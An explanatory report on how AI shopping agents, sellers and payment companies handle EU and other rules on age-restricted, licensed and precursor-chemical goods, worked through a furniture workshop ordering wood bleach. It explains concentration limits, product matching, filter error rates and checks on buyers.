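# How AI shopping agents should handle regulated goods and precursor chemicals

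## How AI agents buy things and which goods are restricted

A shopping agent is an AI system that selects goods and places or completes orders for a user. The user states a need in ordinary language ("reorder the printer ink, and find a desk lamp under 40 euros"), and the agent searches, compares products, fills in the delivery address and, if the user has given it a way to pay, buys. Nearly everything people buy this way is available to anyone who can pay, but regulated goods can be lawfully sold, purchased, possessed or exported only under conditions such as the buyer's age, a licence, a maximum strength or an approved destination. Legislators mostly wrote those conditions for a human buyer and a seller who could question them. Placing an agent between the two changes who has which information, and therefore who can check whether the conditions are met.

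### From request to delivery

A typical agent purchase involves five parties. The user buys the goods. The agent provider, such as OpenAI or Google, runs the agent. The seller supplies the goods and is the other party to the sale. A platform, such as the marketplace Etsy or the checkout service Shopify, often connects the user and the seller. A payment company, either a card network or a processor such as Stripe, moves the money.

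The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of message formats that OpenAI launched in September 2025, shows the steps most clearly because its documents specify who sends what to whom. OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes a process that begins before anyone shops, when sellers send OpenAI a product feed with identifiers, descriptions, prices, stock and delivery details. They can refresh this feed as often as every 15 minutes. When a user picks something, ChatGPT collects the buyer's details, delivery details and payment method, then sends them to the seller's servers, which open a checkout session. The seller validates the data, works out delivery options and tax, runs its own fraud analysis, and accepts or declines the order. ChatGPT shows the user the result, and the seller ships the goods. The seller, not OpenAI, is the "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale and takes the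 payment.

Payment is handled separately. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment company receives the card number, a maximum amount, an expiry time, an identifier for the seller, some risk scores and, optionally, a billing address. It returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the seller. The format has a free-form slot for extra data but no dedicated field for the goods. A payment company can therefore know that a user is about to spend up to 80 euros at a hardware shop without knowing whether the user is buying sandpaper or a regulated chemical. The spec leaves the seller and its payment company responsible for compliance.

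| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The items, the total, the card | The legal status of each item |
| Agent provider | The request, the conversation around it, the whole basket | The seller's own records and licences |
| Platform | Listings and orders that pass through it | The conversation, and orders placed elsewhere |
| Seller | The items it is selling, the buyer's name and address | The conversation, and items from other sellers |
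| Payment company | The card, the amount, the seller | The goods and their intended use |

When a user tells the assistant "I need to lift a water stain out of an oak table", the agent provider learns the purpose of the purchase but the seller does not. The seller usually has the legal duty to check, yet receives only a name, an address and a product code.

The user's approval gives the agent permission to spend money, and some protocols back it with a mandate, a signed digital record of what the user authorised. Approval doesn't establish entitlement, which is the buyer's legal right to acquire the particular good. For example, a sixteen-year-old can approve a wine order with their own fingerprint even where the law bars them from buying wine.

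### Three arrangements

Buying inside an assistant through a commerce protocol, as above, is the tidiest arrangement. The other main protocol of this kind is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google released in January 2026. The seller's system gives each checkout a status, which determines what the agent can do next. In the protocol's *Checkout Capability* (2026), "incomplete" means that information is missing, "ready for complete" means that the agent can finish the order, and "requires escalation" means that the agent has to stop and let the buyer complete the purchase at a web address the seller supplies. The current text of *Checkout Capability* gives an example of a checkout with three problems. The agent can correct an invalid phone number by itself, but it has to hand over to the buyer to choose a delivery slot and to review a high-value order.

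None of those three problems is legal, but the same mechanism could be used for an age or licence check. Nickerson (2026), in *Five Questions In-house Counsel Should Ask About Agentic Commerce*, lists regulatory constraints among the reasons for sending a transaction back to the user. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* describes the same pattern, in which an eligible agent completes the order directly and otherwise the buyer is sent to the seller's checkout with the details already filled in. All of this works only if the seller knows that the item needs a check and sets the status accordingly.

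In the second arrangement, the agent operates an ordinary website. Agentic browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet do this, as do the agent modes of general assistants. According to Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, the agent reads the page's code, uses the labels that websites provide for screen readers, checks screenshots to confirm what happened, and fills in the form fields one by one. Much of the appeal is that the seller needs no special integration. But without one, the agent meets every question the seller wrote for humans, including tick-boxes that read "I confirm I am over 18" or "I am buying for professional use". The agent can tick the box, but it is much less clear whether anybody has then made a declaration.

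In the third arrangement, users install agents such as OpenClaw, Agent Zero or Hermes Agent on their own devices instead of using a hosted service. These agents visit shops by controlling a browser or by writing and running code, and they have no credentials from the card networks. A seller may be able to read the software's self-reported name or a cryptographic signature (a method called Web Bot Auth), but some agents send neither. Mastercard warns that the seller then cannot distinguish a legitimate customer's agent from a malicious actor using the same framework. It still advises sellers to let such agents browse freely and to add friction at checkout, such as an account login, a text-message confirmation or a purchase limit. This advice suits a company that earns money from completed card payments, and it is probably good for ordinary goods such as desk lamps. But these measures address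 fraud, so a buyer with a valid card and a verified phone would pass them all even without the licence needed for a regulated product.

The arrangements also differ in who can enforce a rule about goods. When an agent buys through a protocol, its provider can screen the product feed and the seller can stop the checkout. When an agent uses a website, the provider can still restrain it, but the only product information is what the page contains. When an agent runs on the user's own device, the seller's checkout may be the only safeguard outside the user's control, unless the supplier of the software or of the underlying AI model has built one in.

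### The market in late 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products within ChatGPT, on 29 September 2025. It started with Etsy sellers, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 24 March, acknowledged that the first version had lacked flexibility and said the company would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) reported difficulties that included signing up merchants, handling baskets with several items and keeping product data accurate. Accurate product data also matters for regulated goods, because a check on a chemical's strength relies on the strength stated in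 the listing.

The retreat arguably helped compliance, because it sent buyers back to the pages where sellers already have age gates and licence questions. But on 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay at sellers' existing checkouts too. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check, and the card network issues a substitute card number for that purchase. Sellers' fraud filters may still decline the order. Only US Pro subscribers who are 18 or older and hold eligible US cards can use the wallet.

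For now, a human still looks at every ChatGPT Wallet order. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, which Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) covered in June, is also meant to include spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Users choose these limits to protect their money, and only the category limit relates even loosely to whether they may lawfully own the item.

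AI agents don't do much buying yet. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (NPR, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend, but "using AI" can mean asking for gift ideas. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, and that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. However, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security firm Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after Meta and others launched consumer agents. Cheq sells agent verification, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. Retailers disagree about whether to admit agents, and *Some retailers try blocking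 agentic AI shoppers* (Marketplace, 2026) lists Amazon among those that block them.

Agents also make many mistakes. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the 330 trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. None of the products was regulated, so the test didn't measure legal compliance, but agents that miss such questions may also fail to ask about a licence.

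The workshop example below is set in the EU, where the newest services are mostly not yet available. Google limits checkout through its protocol to products eligible in the United States, Canada and Australia, and Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* lists only the United Kingdom as a later addition. ChatGPT Wallet is available only in the US. A European business that wants an agent to buy for it in December 2026 will therefore most likely use one that operates ordinary websites, either as a hosted service or on the business's own computer.

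### Kinds of restriction

It helps to sort regulated goods by the condition attached to them, because each condition calls for a different piece of knowledge.

| Condition | Everyday example | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Banned outright | A space heater under a government stop-sale order | The exact model |
| Licence or professional status | Professional-grade weedkiller in the EU | Whether the buyer holds the required certificate |
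| Age | A bottle of wine | The buyer's age |
| Quantity | Certain decongestant tablets in the US | How much the same person has recently bought |
| Destination | Night-vision binoculars posted abroad | Where they are going and who will use them |
| Reporting only | A common workshop solvent on the EU's precursor list | Whether anything about the order is suspicious |

An agent can resolve the first row using the product page and a recall database. The next two rows require facts about a person. Quantity requires that person's purchase history, possibly across several shops, and destination requires facts about someone who may not be a party to the sale. The last row differs from the others because the sale is lawful and anyone may buy, but the seller has a duty to act if an order looks suspicious.

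A product can belong in more than one row, and its concentration often determines whether it belongs in any. The same cleaning product can be unrestricted as a weak solution but require a licence as a strong one, even when the two listings have nearly identical names and pictures.

Agent providers can avoid most of this sorting by excluding whole categories. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, prohibit shopping listings for alcoholic drinks above 0.5%, tobacco and nicotine, prescription-only medicines, firearms, bomb precursors and "dangerous chemicals and hazardous materials". The list is far stricter than the law, since adults can legally buy wine. The extra strictness is reasonable for a company that would otherwise have to verify ages in every market it serves. But the policies only cover listings and merchants in OpenAI's own shopping experiences. OpenAI's *Using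 Operator in line with our policies* sets broader terms for an agent working on other websites. The user must be at least 18 and may not use the agent for illegal activities. The ban on illegal activities is only useful if the agent can tell which purchases are illegal, and for most rows of the table the product page doesn't include that information.

### Why precursors are hard

A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that can also be used to make explosives, illegal drugs or chemical weapons. EU law divides explosives precursors into two groups, restricted and reportable. Members of the public need a licence to buy restricted precursors. Anyone may buy reportable precursors, but sellers must report suspicious transactions.

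A seller can check a document at the time of sale to confirm that a wine buyer is old enough. The harm from a precursor chemical depends on what someone does with it later, which no document can show, and a dangerous order can look exactly like a harmless one. The law therefore relies on what a seller can observe, such as the concentration, the quantity, the buyer's trade, and whether the stated use makes sense.

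These are rough proxies, and almost every purchase they apply to is innocent. Gardeners, cleaners, hairdressers, laboratories and schools all buy chemicals that appear on some list. As an invented example, suppose one buyer in 100,000 intends harm, and a screening rule catches 99% of such buyers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 buyers, the rule will probably flag the dangerous one, along with about 1,000 innocent ones. The real rate of harmful intent is unknown and may well be lower, which would mean more innocent buyers flagged for each dangerous one.

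An agent can therefore make two kinds of error. It makes an unlawful completion when it completes an order even though the law forbids the sale or a required check is missing, and a wrongful refusal when it declines an order for goods the buyer was entitled to buy. Refusing everything that sounds like a chemical would prevent most unlawful completions but cause a great many wrongful refusals, mostly of tradespeople who need the goods for work.

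### The workshop order

For example, a furniture-restoration workshop in an EU country might ask its agent to restock twelve items. Ten are ordinary goods, such as sandpaper, brushes, wax and brass hinges, so the agent should simply buy them.

The eleventh is a wood bleach, which restorers use to lighten timber and remove stains. EU explosives law restricts its active ingredient above a set concentration, so whether the bleach is a restricted precursor depends on the product's strength. If it is, the licence requirement applies to members of the public but not to a business that needs the chemical for its work. The seller will have to check that the workshop is such a business, and the agent may be the only one there to answer the seller's questions.

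The twelfth is a thermal camera, useful for finding damp and loose veneer, and it ships from the United States. A shop in Ohio could sell the same camera to a local customer with few formalities, but export rules apply if it sends the camera abroad. Those rules can depend on the camera's specification, the destination, the end user (whoever finally uses it) and the end use.

The owner mentions none of this in the request, which is a shopping list probably copied from the last one. The items will likely come from several sellers, and each will see only its own order, so the bleach supplier won't see the order for the camera. Only the owner and the agent have the whole list, and the agent also has whatever it knows about the workshop. Nothing on the list marks items eleven and twelve as different from the other ten.

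## Recognising a restricted item before it is ordered

To pick the wood bleach out of a twelve-item order, an agent has to match a product page to a legal text. The page describes the product by brand and use, while the law describes a chemical by name, number and strength. Nobody can check whether the buyer is entitled to the product until the two are matched.

### How a precursor list works

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is the explosives law behind the workshop example. As adopted, its Annex I lists nine restricted precursors, which the law keeps from the public above a set concentration. Annex II lists nine reportable ones, including acetone, a common solvent.

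Each entry carries a CAS number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service, a registry of chemicals, assigns to a single substance. The number stays the same across languages and brand names, so it is the best identifier for software to match on. Software can also check the number for typing errors by multiplying the digits before the last one by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, and adding the results. The total should end in the same digit as the CAS number. For hydrogen peroxide, 7722-84-1, the total is 111, so both end in 1.

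Most Annex I entries are simple to read once it is clear that they can contain two limits. The first is the strength up to which anyone may buy. The second is the highest strength for which a country may license a member of the public. Hydrogen peroxide has limits of 12% and 35% by weight:

| Strength by weight | Member of the public | Business that needs it for its trade |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12% | May buy | May buy |
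| Above 12% and up to 35% | Needs a licence, if the country issues one | May buy after the seller's checks |
| Above 35% | May not buy | May buy after the seller's checks |

Five of the nine restricted substances have no second limit, so no country can license the public to buy them above the first.

A weak solution can still be regulated. Anyone can buy 6% hydrogen peroxide, for example, but the seller must still report suspicious orders. The only exemption from that duty is for a uniform mixture of more than five ingredients in which every listed substance is below 1%. An agent that records a product as "unrestricted" should therefore not also record it as "unregulated".

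Mixtures cause most of the practical trouble. The limit applies to the listed substance's share of the mixture, whatever the product is called. For chlorates and perchlorates, a family of salts, the law adds the shares together, so a mixture containing two of them at 25% each is restricted even though the limit for each is 40%. For ammonium nitrate, used in fertiliser, the limit is 16% *nitrogen*, which corresponds to 45.7% of the compound itself. Software that compared the compound's percentage with the 16% limit would restrict fertilisers that the law does not. Aluminium is reportable only as a fine powder, and the law exempts finished objects such as ladders.

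Even within the EU, whether a member of the public can buy a restricted explosives precursor depends on the country. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 of the 27 member states, including France, Italy and Poland, as prohibiting sales to the public, so no licence to buy is available there. Eight others have some form of licensing, though Portugal licenses only one substance and Slovakia three. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the country table cites a national law without stating whether it prohibits or licenses sales.

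Member states may also lower a limit, restrict a reportable substance above a strength they choose, or control a substance that is in neither annex. An agent working only from the two annexes will miss these national measures. The European Commission publishes its country table for human readers. Seven entries carry the remark "No further information received". Somebody would have to convert the table into machine-readable data and keep it current before an agent could rely on it.

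### Rules outside the EU

Great Britain started from the same EU rules but has since moved away from them. Under the Poisons Act 1972, members of the public need a Home Office licence for the stronger precursors, and the limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12%, as in the EU. Since October 2023, they have also needed a licence for hexamine, which is only reportable under the EU law as adopted.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban on selling strong explosives precursors to the public. Its best-known retail limits apply to drug precursors. For example, a shop may sell one customer no more than 3.6 grams a day of certain decongestant ingredients. A separate federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, set security rules for factories, warehouses and other sites holding dangerous chemicals. Congress let it expire in July 2023 and had not revived it two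 years later. The lapse has limited relevance to shopping agents because the programme didn't license shoppers.

China's rules were the strictest of the four. State Council regulations of 2011 barred individuals from buying any chemical on the police list of explosives precursors, and required organisations that bought them to document a lawful use.

The same bottle of strong peroxide could therefore be an ordinary purchase for a household in Ohio, a licensed one in Leeds and a prohibited one in Lyon or Shanghai. The agent has to apply the law of the place where the goods are going as well as that of the place where the seller is. (Export classification is a further question.)

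### What an agent needs to match a product

Four facts do most of the work.

| Fact | Why it matters | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Connects the product to a list entry | The page gives a brand or a use, such as "stain remover" |
| Concentration | Often decides whether the restriction applies | The page gives no figure, or uses another unit |
| Pack size | Counts towards sales limits and helps show whether an order is unusual | A multipack hides the total |
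| Jurisdiction | Selects the list and the limits | The billing and delivery countries differ |

The EU explosives law has no minimum quantity, so a small bottle above the concentration limit is as restricted as a drum. Pack size does matter under a retail cap such as the American one, where the total number of grams determines whether the sale is lawful.

Units can also cause errors. Hairdressing suppliers often give peroxide strength in "volumes", and 40 volume is about 12%, which is the legal limit. An agent will flag an ordinary salon product if it reads "40" as a percentage, and will miss a product above the limit if it ignores the number because it has no percent sign.

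Many sellers already hold customs codes for their products. These codes identify some pure chemicals fairly well, but they are a poor substitute for the CAS number when the product is a mixture. The European Union lists the same mixture code for eight of the nine restricted substances, marked "ex" to show that only some of the goods under that code are meant. Matching on it would also flag a large number of harmless preparations.

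### How often listings lack it

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) coordinates inspections of online sales by national authorities. It announced that a round in 2025 would check household goods and chemicals sold online against restrictions and labelling rules, with results due in 2026, according to the regulatory news service Chemycal (2023). *Selling Chemicals Online*, by the regulatory consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, reports the agency's latest finding, presumably from the 2025 round, that most of the hazard information was non-compliant.

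Nexreg (2023), another consultancy, reports the results of an earlier round of inspections in 2020. Inspectors checked 2,752 products against the EU's rules on classification, labelling and packaging, and 75% failed. Of 2,692 products checked against restrictions on particular substances, 78% failed. About 41% of the substances on sale had no hazard information in the online advertisement.

These rates overstate how common violations are across the whole market. According to ChemistryViews' *Products Sold Online often do not Comply with EU Chemicals Regulations*, inspectors in 29 countries deliberately looked where they expected violations. ECHA's *Forum REF-8 project report on enforcement of CLP, REACH and BPR duties* (2021) cautions that the results don't necessarily represent the European market. ECHA's *82 % of inspected internet advertisements for hazardous chemicals lack required warning*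 (2018) had already reported that 1,083 of 1,314 advertisements failed inspection, mostly because they lacked the required information on hazards.

The inspectors were checking for the hazard warnings that the law requires in advertisements, and a page can omit the warning but still state the concentration, or the reverse. Still, a seller who omits a legally required warning probably hasn't taken much care over a CAS number.

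For an agent, an active "buy" button is very weak evidence that anyone is allowed to buy a product. The 2020 inspectors looked at products containing restricted substances that can cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, which only professional users should be able to get. Fibre2Fashion's *78% of inspected products sold online breach EU chemicals laws* reports that consumers could buy 99% of these products, including ordinary ones such as solder containing lead.

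Pesticides show a similar pattern. Germany's consumer protection and food safety office (BVL) found that half of the online offers it inspected were unlawful (*Pflanzenschutzmittel im Internet*, 2026). Listings for non-chemical products also break the rules. *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes checks on nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products. Of these, 42% lacked required details, even though the share of marketplaces registered with the EU's product safety portal had risen from 53% to 91% in a year.

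A shop's listing can lack information because the product's own label lacks it. EU rules require a 16-character code on the label of many hazardous mixtures, so that poison centres can look up what is in them. In *European Union publishes enforcement results showing significant poison notification deficiencies* (2026), Freyr Solutions reports that of 1,597 mixtures inspected in 18 countries, 15% lacked the code and 19% had not been notified to poison centres.

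For other goods, only laboratory tests could find the problem. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Enforcement of e-commerce articles* (2026) describes tests on 139 toys, pieces of jewellery, electronic goods and soft plastic items. The agency found illegal levels of chemicals in 72% of the items from drop-shipping stores (shops that pass orders on to a supplier and hold no stock), 64% of those from marketplaces and 26% of those from conventional web shops. The samples were small, but the gap is wide enough that an agent could reasonably treat the type of shop as a warning sign. The agency also found that items already reported to Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, were largely still on the market. An agent could usefully search Safety Gate before it buys, with little effort.

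Better data is coming slowly. Eurofins' *Chemicals* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed new labelling requirements for advertisements and distance sales until 1 January 2028. EU Transition Pathways, an EU site for industry, describes a common platform for chemicals data drawn from more than 70 pieces of legislation, and a compulsory digital product passport for detergents. A passport that software could read would be very useful to an agent, but one that covers only detergents won't help much with other products, such as wood bleach.

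### Lists, flags and judgement

The main ways for an agent provider to recognise restricted goods are matching products against a fixed list, relying on a restriction flag in the seller's product data, and asking a language model to judge from the product page.

Checking products against a fixed list gives the same result every time, and an auditor can see which version of the list was in force on a given day. But the check needs an identifier and a strength, which the listing may not have. A crude check that searches for names also produces false matches. It would flag "acetone-free nail polish remover" because the name includes acetone, a reportable precursor, even though the product contains none.

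A flag set by the seller is based on better information. EU explosives law already requires suppliers to tell the businesses they supply that a product contains a regulated precursor, and sellers must make sure that their sales staff know which products do. The law doesn't require a field in the product feed that passes this information to an agent. Adding one would take little work, since the seller must hold the information anyway, and it is probably the most useful change. The flag could then trigger the escalation status that the Universal Commerce Protocol already has.

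The sellers most likely to break the rules are also the least likely to set the flag. The 99% figure above came from shops that had failed to apply a restriction. The agent should believe a "restricted" flag, because a seller has little reason to turn customers away unnecessarily. An empty field gives the agent almost no information, and an "unrestricted" flag is only as reliable as the seller who set it.

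A language model copes best with messy product pages. It can work out that a "two-part timber lightener" is probably a peroxide product, read a German label, and interpret "acetone-free" correctly. If the page doesn't give a concentration, though, the model may assume a typical value. Its legal information ends at its training date unless the provider supplies current lists. A seller can also change its answer by writing "no licence required" in the description. Two runs on the same page may give different answers, so the model is not well suited to making the final decision on a legal threshold.

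These methods work better together than as alternatives. The model can find the ingredient and its strength and show where on the page it found them, and ordinary code can then compare the figures with a dated list. The seller's flag can add a restriction but shouldn't be able to remove one. Some products' strength will still be impossible to establish, so the system needs an "undetermined" result for them. If it has only "restricted" and "unrestricted", these products have to default to one or the other, and either default will often be wrong.

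A provider that receives a product feed can check in advance, once for each product, whether it is restricted, and send doubtful cases to a chemist. An agent on an ordinary website has to check during the purchase.

### Why most flags are wrong

Rarity causes the same trouble in recognising regulated items as it does in spotting dangerous buyers. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 orders, of which 100 contain a regulated item. Its filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented for the calculation.)

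The filter flags 99 of the 100 regulated orders and 9,999 of the other 999,900 (1%). Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are correct, which is less than 1%, even though the filter is "99% accurate" on both regulated and unregulated orders.

The same calculation is easier to extend to a second check when it is done in odds. Before the first check, the odds that an order is regulated are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A flag is 99 times as likely on a regulated order as on an ordinary one (99% divided by 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 101. A second flag from an independent, equally accurate check multiplies them by 99 again, to almost even.

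The second check covers only the 10,098 orders that the first one flagged. It keeps the flag on 98 of the 99 regulated orders and 100 of the 9,999 ordinary ones. The provider now has about 198 flags, half of them correct, and has missed two regulated orders instead of one. This seems an excellent trade-off, provided the two checks are independent.

Two models that read the same misleading title will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose half of the first filter's false flags have a cause that also fools the second check. About 5,000 ordinary orders are then still flagged after the second check, along with 50 of the other falsely flagged orders, and only about 2% of the remaining flags are correct.

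| Arrangement | Regulated orders caught, out of 100 | Ordinary orders flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Both must flag, independent | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Both must flag, half the false flags shared | 98 | 5,050 | 2% |
| Either may flag, independent | almost 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

If a provider adds the second check and acts on a flag from either check, it catches about one more regulated order but doubles the false alarms (bottom row).

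A second check should therefore use different evidence, usually the safety data sheet, in which a supplier sets out a chemical product's hazards and hazardous ingredients. In the 2020 inspections that Nexreg summarises, only 5% of 956 products failed the check on safety data sheets, against 75% for labelling. The comparison is rough because the two checks covered different sets of products, but it suggests that the sheet is a better source than the label. Many data sheets give a concentration only as a range, however, and if that range is 10% to 20%, the agent can't tell whether the product is above or below 12%.

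The other way to improve the figures is to run the filter only on categories where regulated orders are more common. If all 100 regulated orders fall among 10,000 orders for chemicals and finishing supplies, a filter run on those alone will flag 99 regulated orders and 99 ordinary ones. However, it will miss any regulated item that a seller has filed under the wrong category.

Even a correct flag means only that the item is regulated. It isn't evidence that the buyer intends harm.

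### Substances that are not on the list yet

All of this assumes that the list is complete. In 2026 the EU added nine substances to its drug-precursor list through Delegated Regulation 2026/314. Before the additions took effect, an agent with an exact copy of the list and flawless product data would have matched none of the nine.

Lists of controlled drug precursors are especially likely to be out of date, because illicit producers respond to a new control by switching to a close chemical relative that isn't yet listed. The authorities have to notice the substitute, establish what it is for and go through a legal procedure before they can add it. By then, producers may be using another substitute.

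The procedure for changing the lists under the explosives law can be long. The Commission must consult industry and national experts, and produce an analysis showing that the change is unlikely to burden businesses or consumers disproportionately. The European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that by two more. Each new substance needs a separate act. An urgent procedure takes effect at once, but even this covers only changes to existing limits and additions to the reportable list. The legislature has to amend the law itself to make a new substance *restricted* across the EU. A country can act sooner on its own territory, which is one reason national lists differ.

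The delay is justified because every addition affects people who have been buying the substance for years, and a careless one would make schools or farmers complete paperwork to get their normal supplies. An agent provider could reasonably act before the law changes by having a model look for chemicals that resemble listed ones and send products containing them for human review. But calling a product restricted because of that resemblance would impose a prohibition that no legislature has passed. Chemical resemblance is a poor guide to legal status, and a very large number of harmless products contain a relative of a listed chemical.

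A provider can, without controversy, keep its own copy of the restricted-items list current. Each entry needs a start date as well as a limit, because an order placed in March and repeated in September may fall under different rules. For the same reason, a "buy the same again" instruction should trigger a new check.

### The wood bleach

The workshop's agent is using an ordinary website, where it finds a page that reads roughly "Wood bleach, 1 litre, removes stains and lightens timber". A search of the annexes for "wood bleach" finds nothing, because the phrase describes a use rather than a chemical. Some wood bleaches contain oxalic acid, which is on neither annex. Others, including the one the workshop uses, contain hydrogen peroxide.

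The agent opens the safety data sheet and finds 7722-84-1, the CAS number for hydrogen peroxide, with a concentration of, say, 30%. The bleach is a restricted precursor because that concentration is above 12%. If the product is a two-bottle kit, the agent should use the concentration in the peroxide bottle, not the average across the kit.

If the sheet had given a strength of 10%, the agent could have ordered the bleach along with the sandpaper. If there had been no sheet and no strength on the page, the agent would have had to mark the bleach "undetermined" and ask the seller. Last year's invoice wouldn't be enough to establish the strength, because manufacturers change their formulas.

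A hobbyist in France couldn't lawfully buy this bottle of 30% hydrogen peroxide, and one in a country that licenses the chemical would need a licence. The workshop can buy it as a professional user if it has a demonstrable need for it in its trade, which the seller must verify before the sale. The seller can't determine who is ordering from the product page or the data sheet.

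## Checking who the buyer is and whether they are entitled to buy

The seller who receives the workshop's order for 30% hydrogen peroxide has to find out who placed it and why. Article 8 of the European Union's explosives law sets out different checks for members of the public and professional users.

The purpose of the purchase decides which check applies. A member of the public is any person or company acting for purposes unconnected with their trade, business or profession. A professional user needs the chemical for their own work and doesn't supply it to anyone else. A workshop that buys bleach to treat a customer's table is a professional user. If its owner orders the same bottle through the business to brighten the deck of a private boat, the owner is buying as a member of the public, even if the invoice is in the company's name.

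### What the seller has to verify

For each sale to a member of the public, the seller must check the buyer's proof of identity and licence, then record on the licence how much they bought. Before issuing a licence, a national authority considers the applicant's need, background and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product would do. A licence lasts at most three years, and the authority can suspend or revoke it early. This system suits a shop, where the buyer can hand the licence to the seller to write on. An agent that stores a photograph of the licence can't show whether the authority has since revoked it or how much the buyer has bought elsewhere.

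For a business customer, the seller must request proof of identity from someone entitled to represent the business. It must also ask for the company's name, address, trade and VAT or other registration number, if it has one, and how it intends to use the chemical. The seller then assesses whether the use fits the trade, and may refuse the sale if it has reasonable grounds for doubt. A furniture restorer who wants to lighten oak should pass easily, but a translation agency that gave the same reason would need to explain why it does that work.

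An annex to the law contains a template for the customer's statement, which countries may adopt. The customer lists each product with its amount, concentration and intended use, declares that the use is legitimate, and signs with a name, job title and date. Both the template and the identity rule are written for a human, so an agent can deliver the paperwork but can't be the individual who represents the workshop.

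The seller can skip these requests if it verified the same business within the year before the sale and the new order does not "significantly deviate" from earlier ones. The law gives no figure for a significant deviation, so the seller has to judge. If the seller checked the workshop on 10 March 2026, it needs no new check for an order of the usual litre on 1 March 2027. It does need one for an order on 20 March 2027, or for a sudden order of 50 litres in June 2026. An order that relied on the old check presumably doesn't restart the year, since the seller verified nothing that day. The exemption doesn't apply to members of the public.

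### Guidance for chemical sellers

The chemical industry calls this kind of check "know your customer" (KYC), a term borrowed from banking. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *KYC Tool* (2023), a user guide from a US government laboratory, the practice began in the 1990s after investigations in Iraq and Japan found that governments and terrorist groups had bought chemicals through front companies. A front company can have a real address and a valid registration number, so a seller also needs to ask what the chemical is for.

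In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, launched KYC guidelines for the chemical supply chain. They cover all three kinds of precursor and offer tools for assessing risks and spotting suspicious transactions, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). The guidelines are voluntary, and the word "indicative" appears in their title. The OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes the intended readers as manufacturers, distributors and regulators, especially in countries with few resources.

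Automated buyers don't seem to have been a priority. Indian Chemical News mentions the growth of electronic commerce as a difficulty but doesn't mention AI agents, and neither do the OPCW's notices from 2025. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Review of the Indicative Guidelines* (2025) sought reviewers with experience in chemical sales, supply chains, regulation or "other relevant fields", and specialists in digital identity could have qualified only under the last of these.

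Sandia's tool gives a better idea of what a small supplier might do. It is an Excel workbook in which sales staff enter a contact person, proof of address, a government-issued business number, the type of business and, optionally, an outside reference. It then compares each new order with the customer's past orders and shows warnings in green, yellow or orange. Changes in how a customer places orders count as a possible warning sign. A firm might therefore raise suspicion just by switching from telephone orders to an agent, and would do well to tell its regular suppliers first.

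### What a mandate proves

An agent can prove fairly easily that its user authorised a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, does this with mandates, which originally came in three kinds. The intent mandate set out the conditions under which the agent could buy while the user was away. The cart mandate recorded the user's approval of a particular basket. PayPal, a launch partner, describes the payment mandate as a minimal credential, derived from either of the other two, that lets the card issuer and network see that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

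The current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes, combines intent and cart in a single checkout mandate. The mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it refers to a finished basket. The payment mandate has the same two forms. With the user present, the process runs as follows:

1. The seller draws up the checkout, with its items and prices, and signs it.
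2. The agent prepares both mandates, each of which includes a hash of the signed checkout. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the original changes, so nobody can later swap the items unnoticed.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the user the purchase. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates.
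4. The seller verifies the checkout mandate, and the companies handling the payment verify the payment mandate.

If the user will be away, they approve open mandates in advance. These also contain the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the seller checks the basket against every condition in the open mandates. For example, the workshop's owner could approve one litre of a particular wood bleach, from either of two shops, for up to 40 euros.

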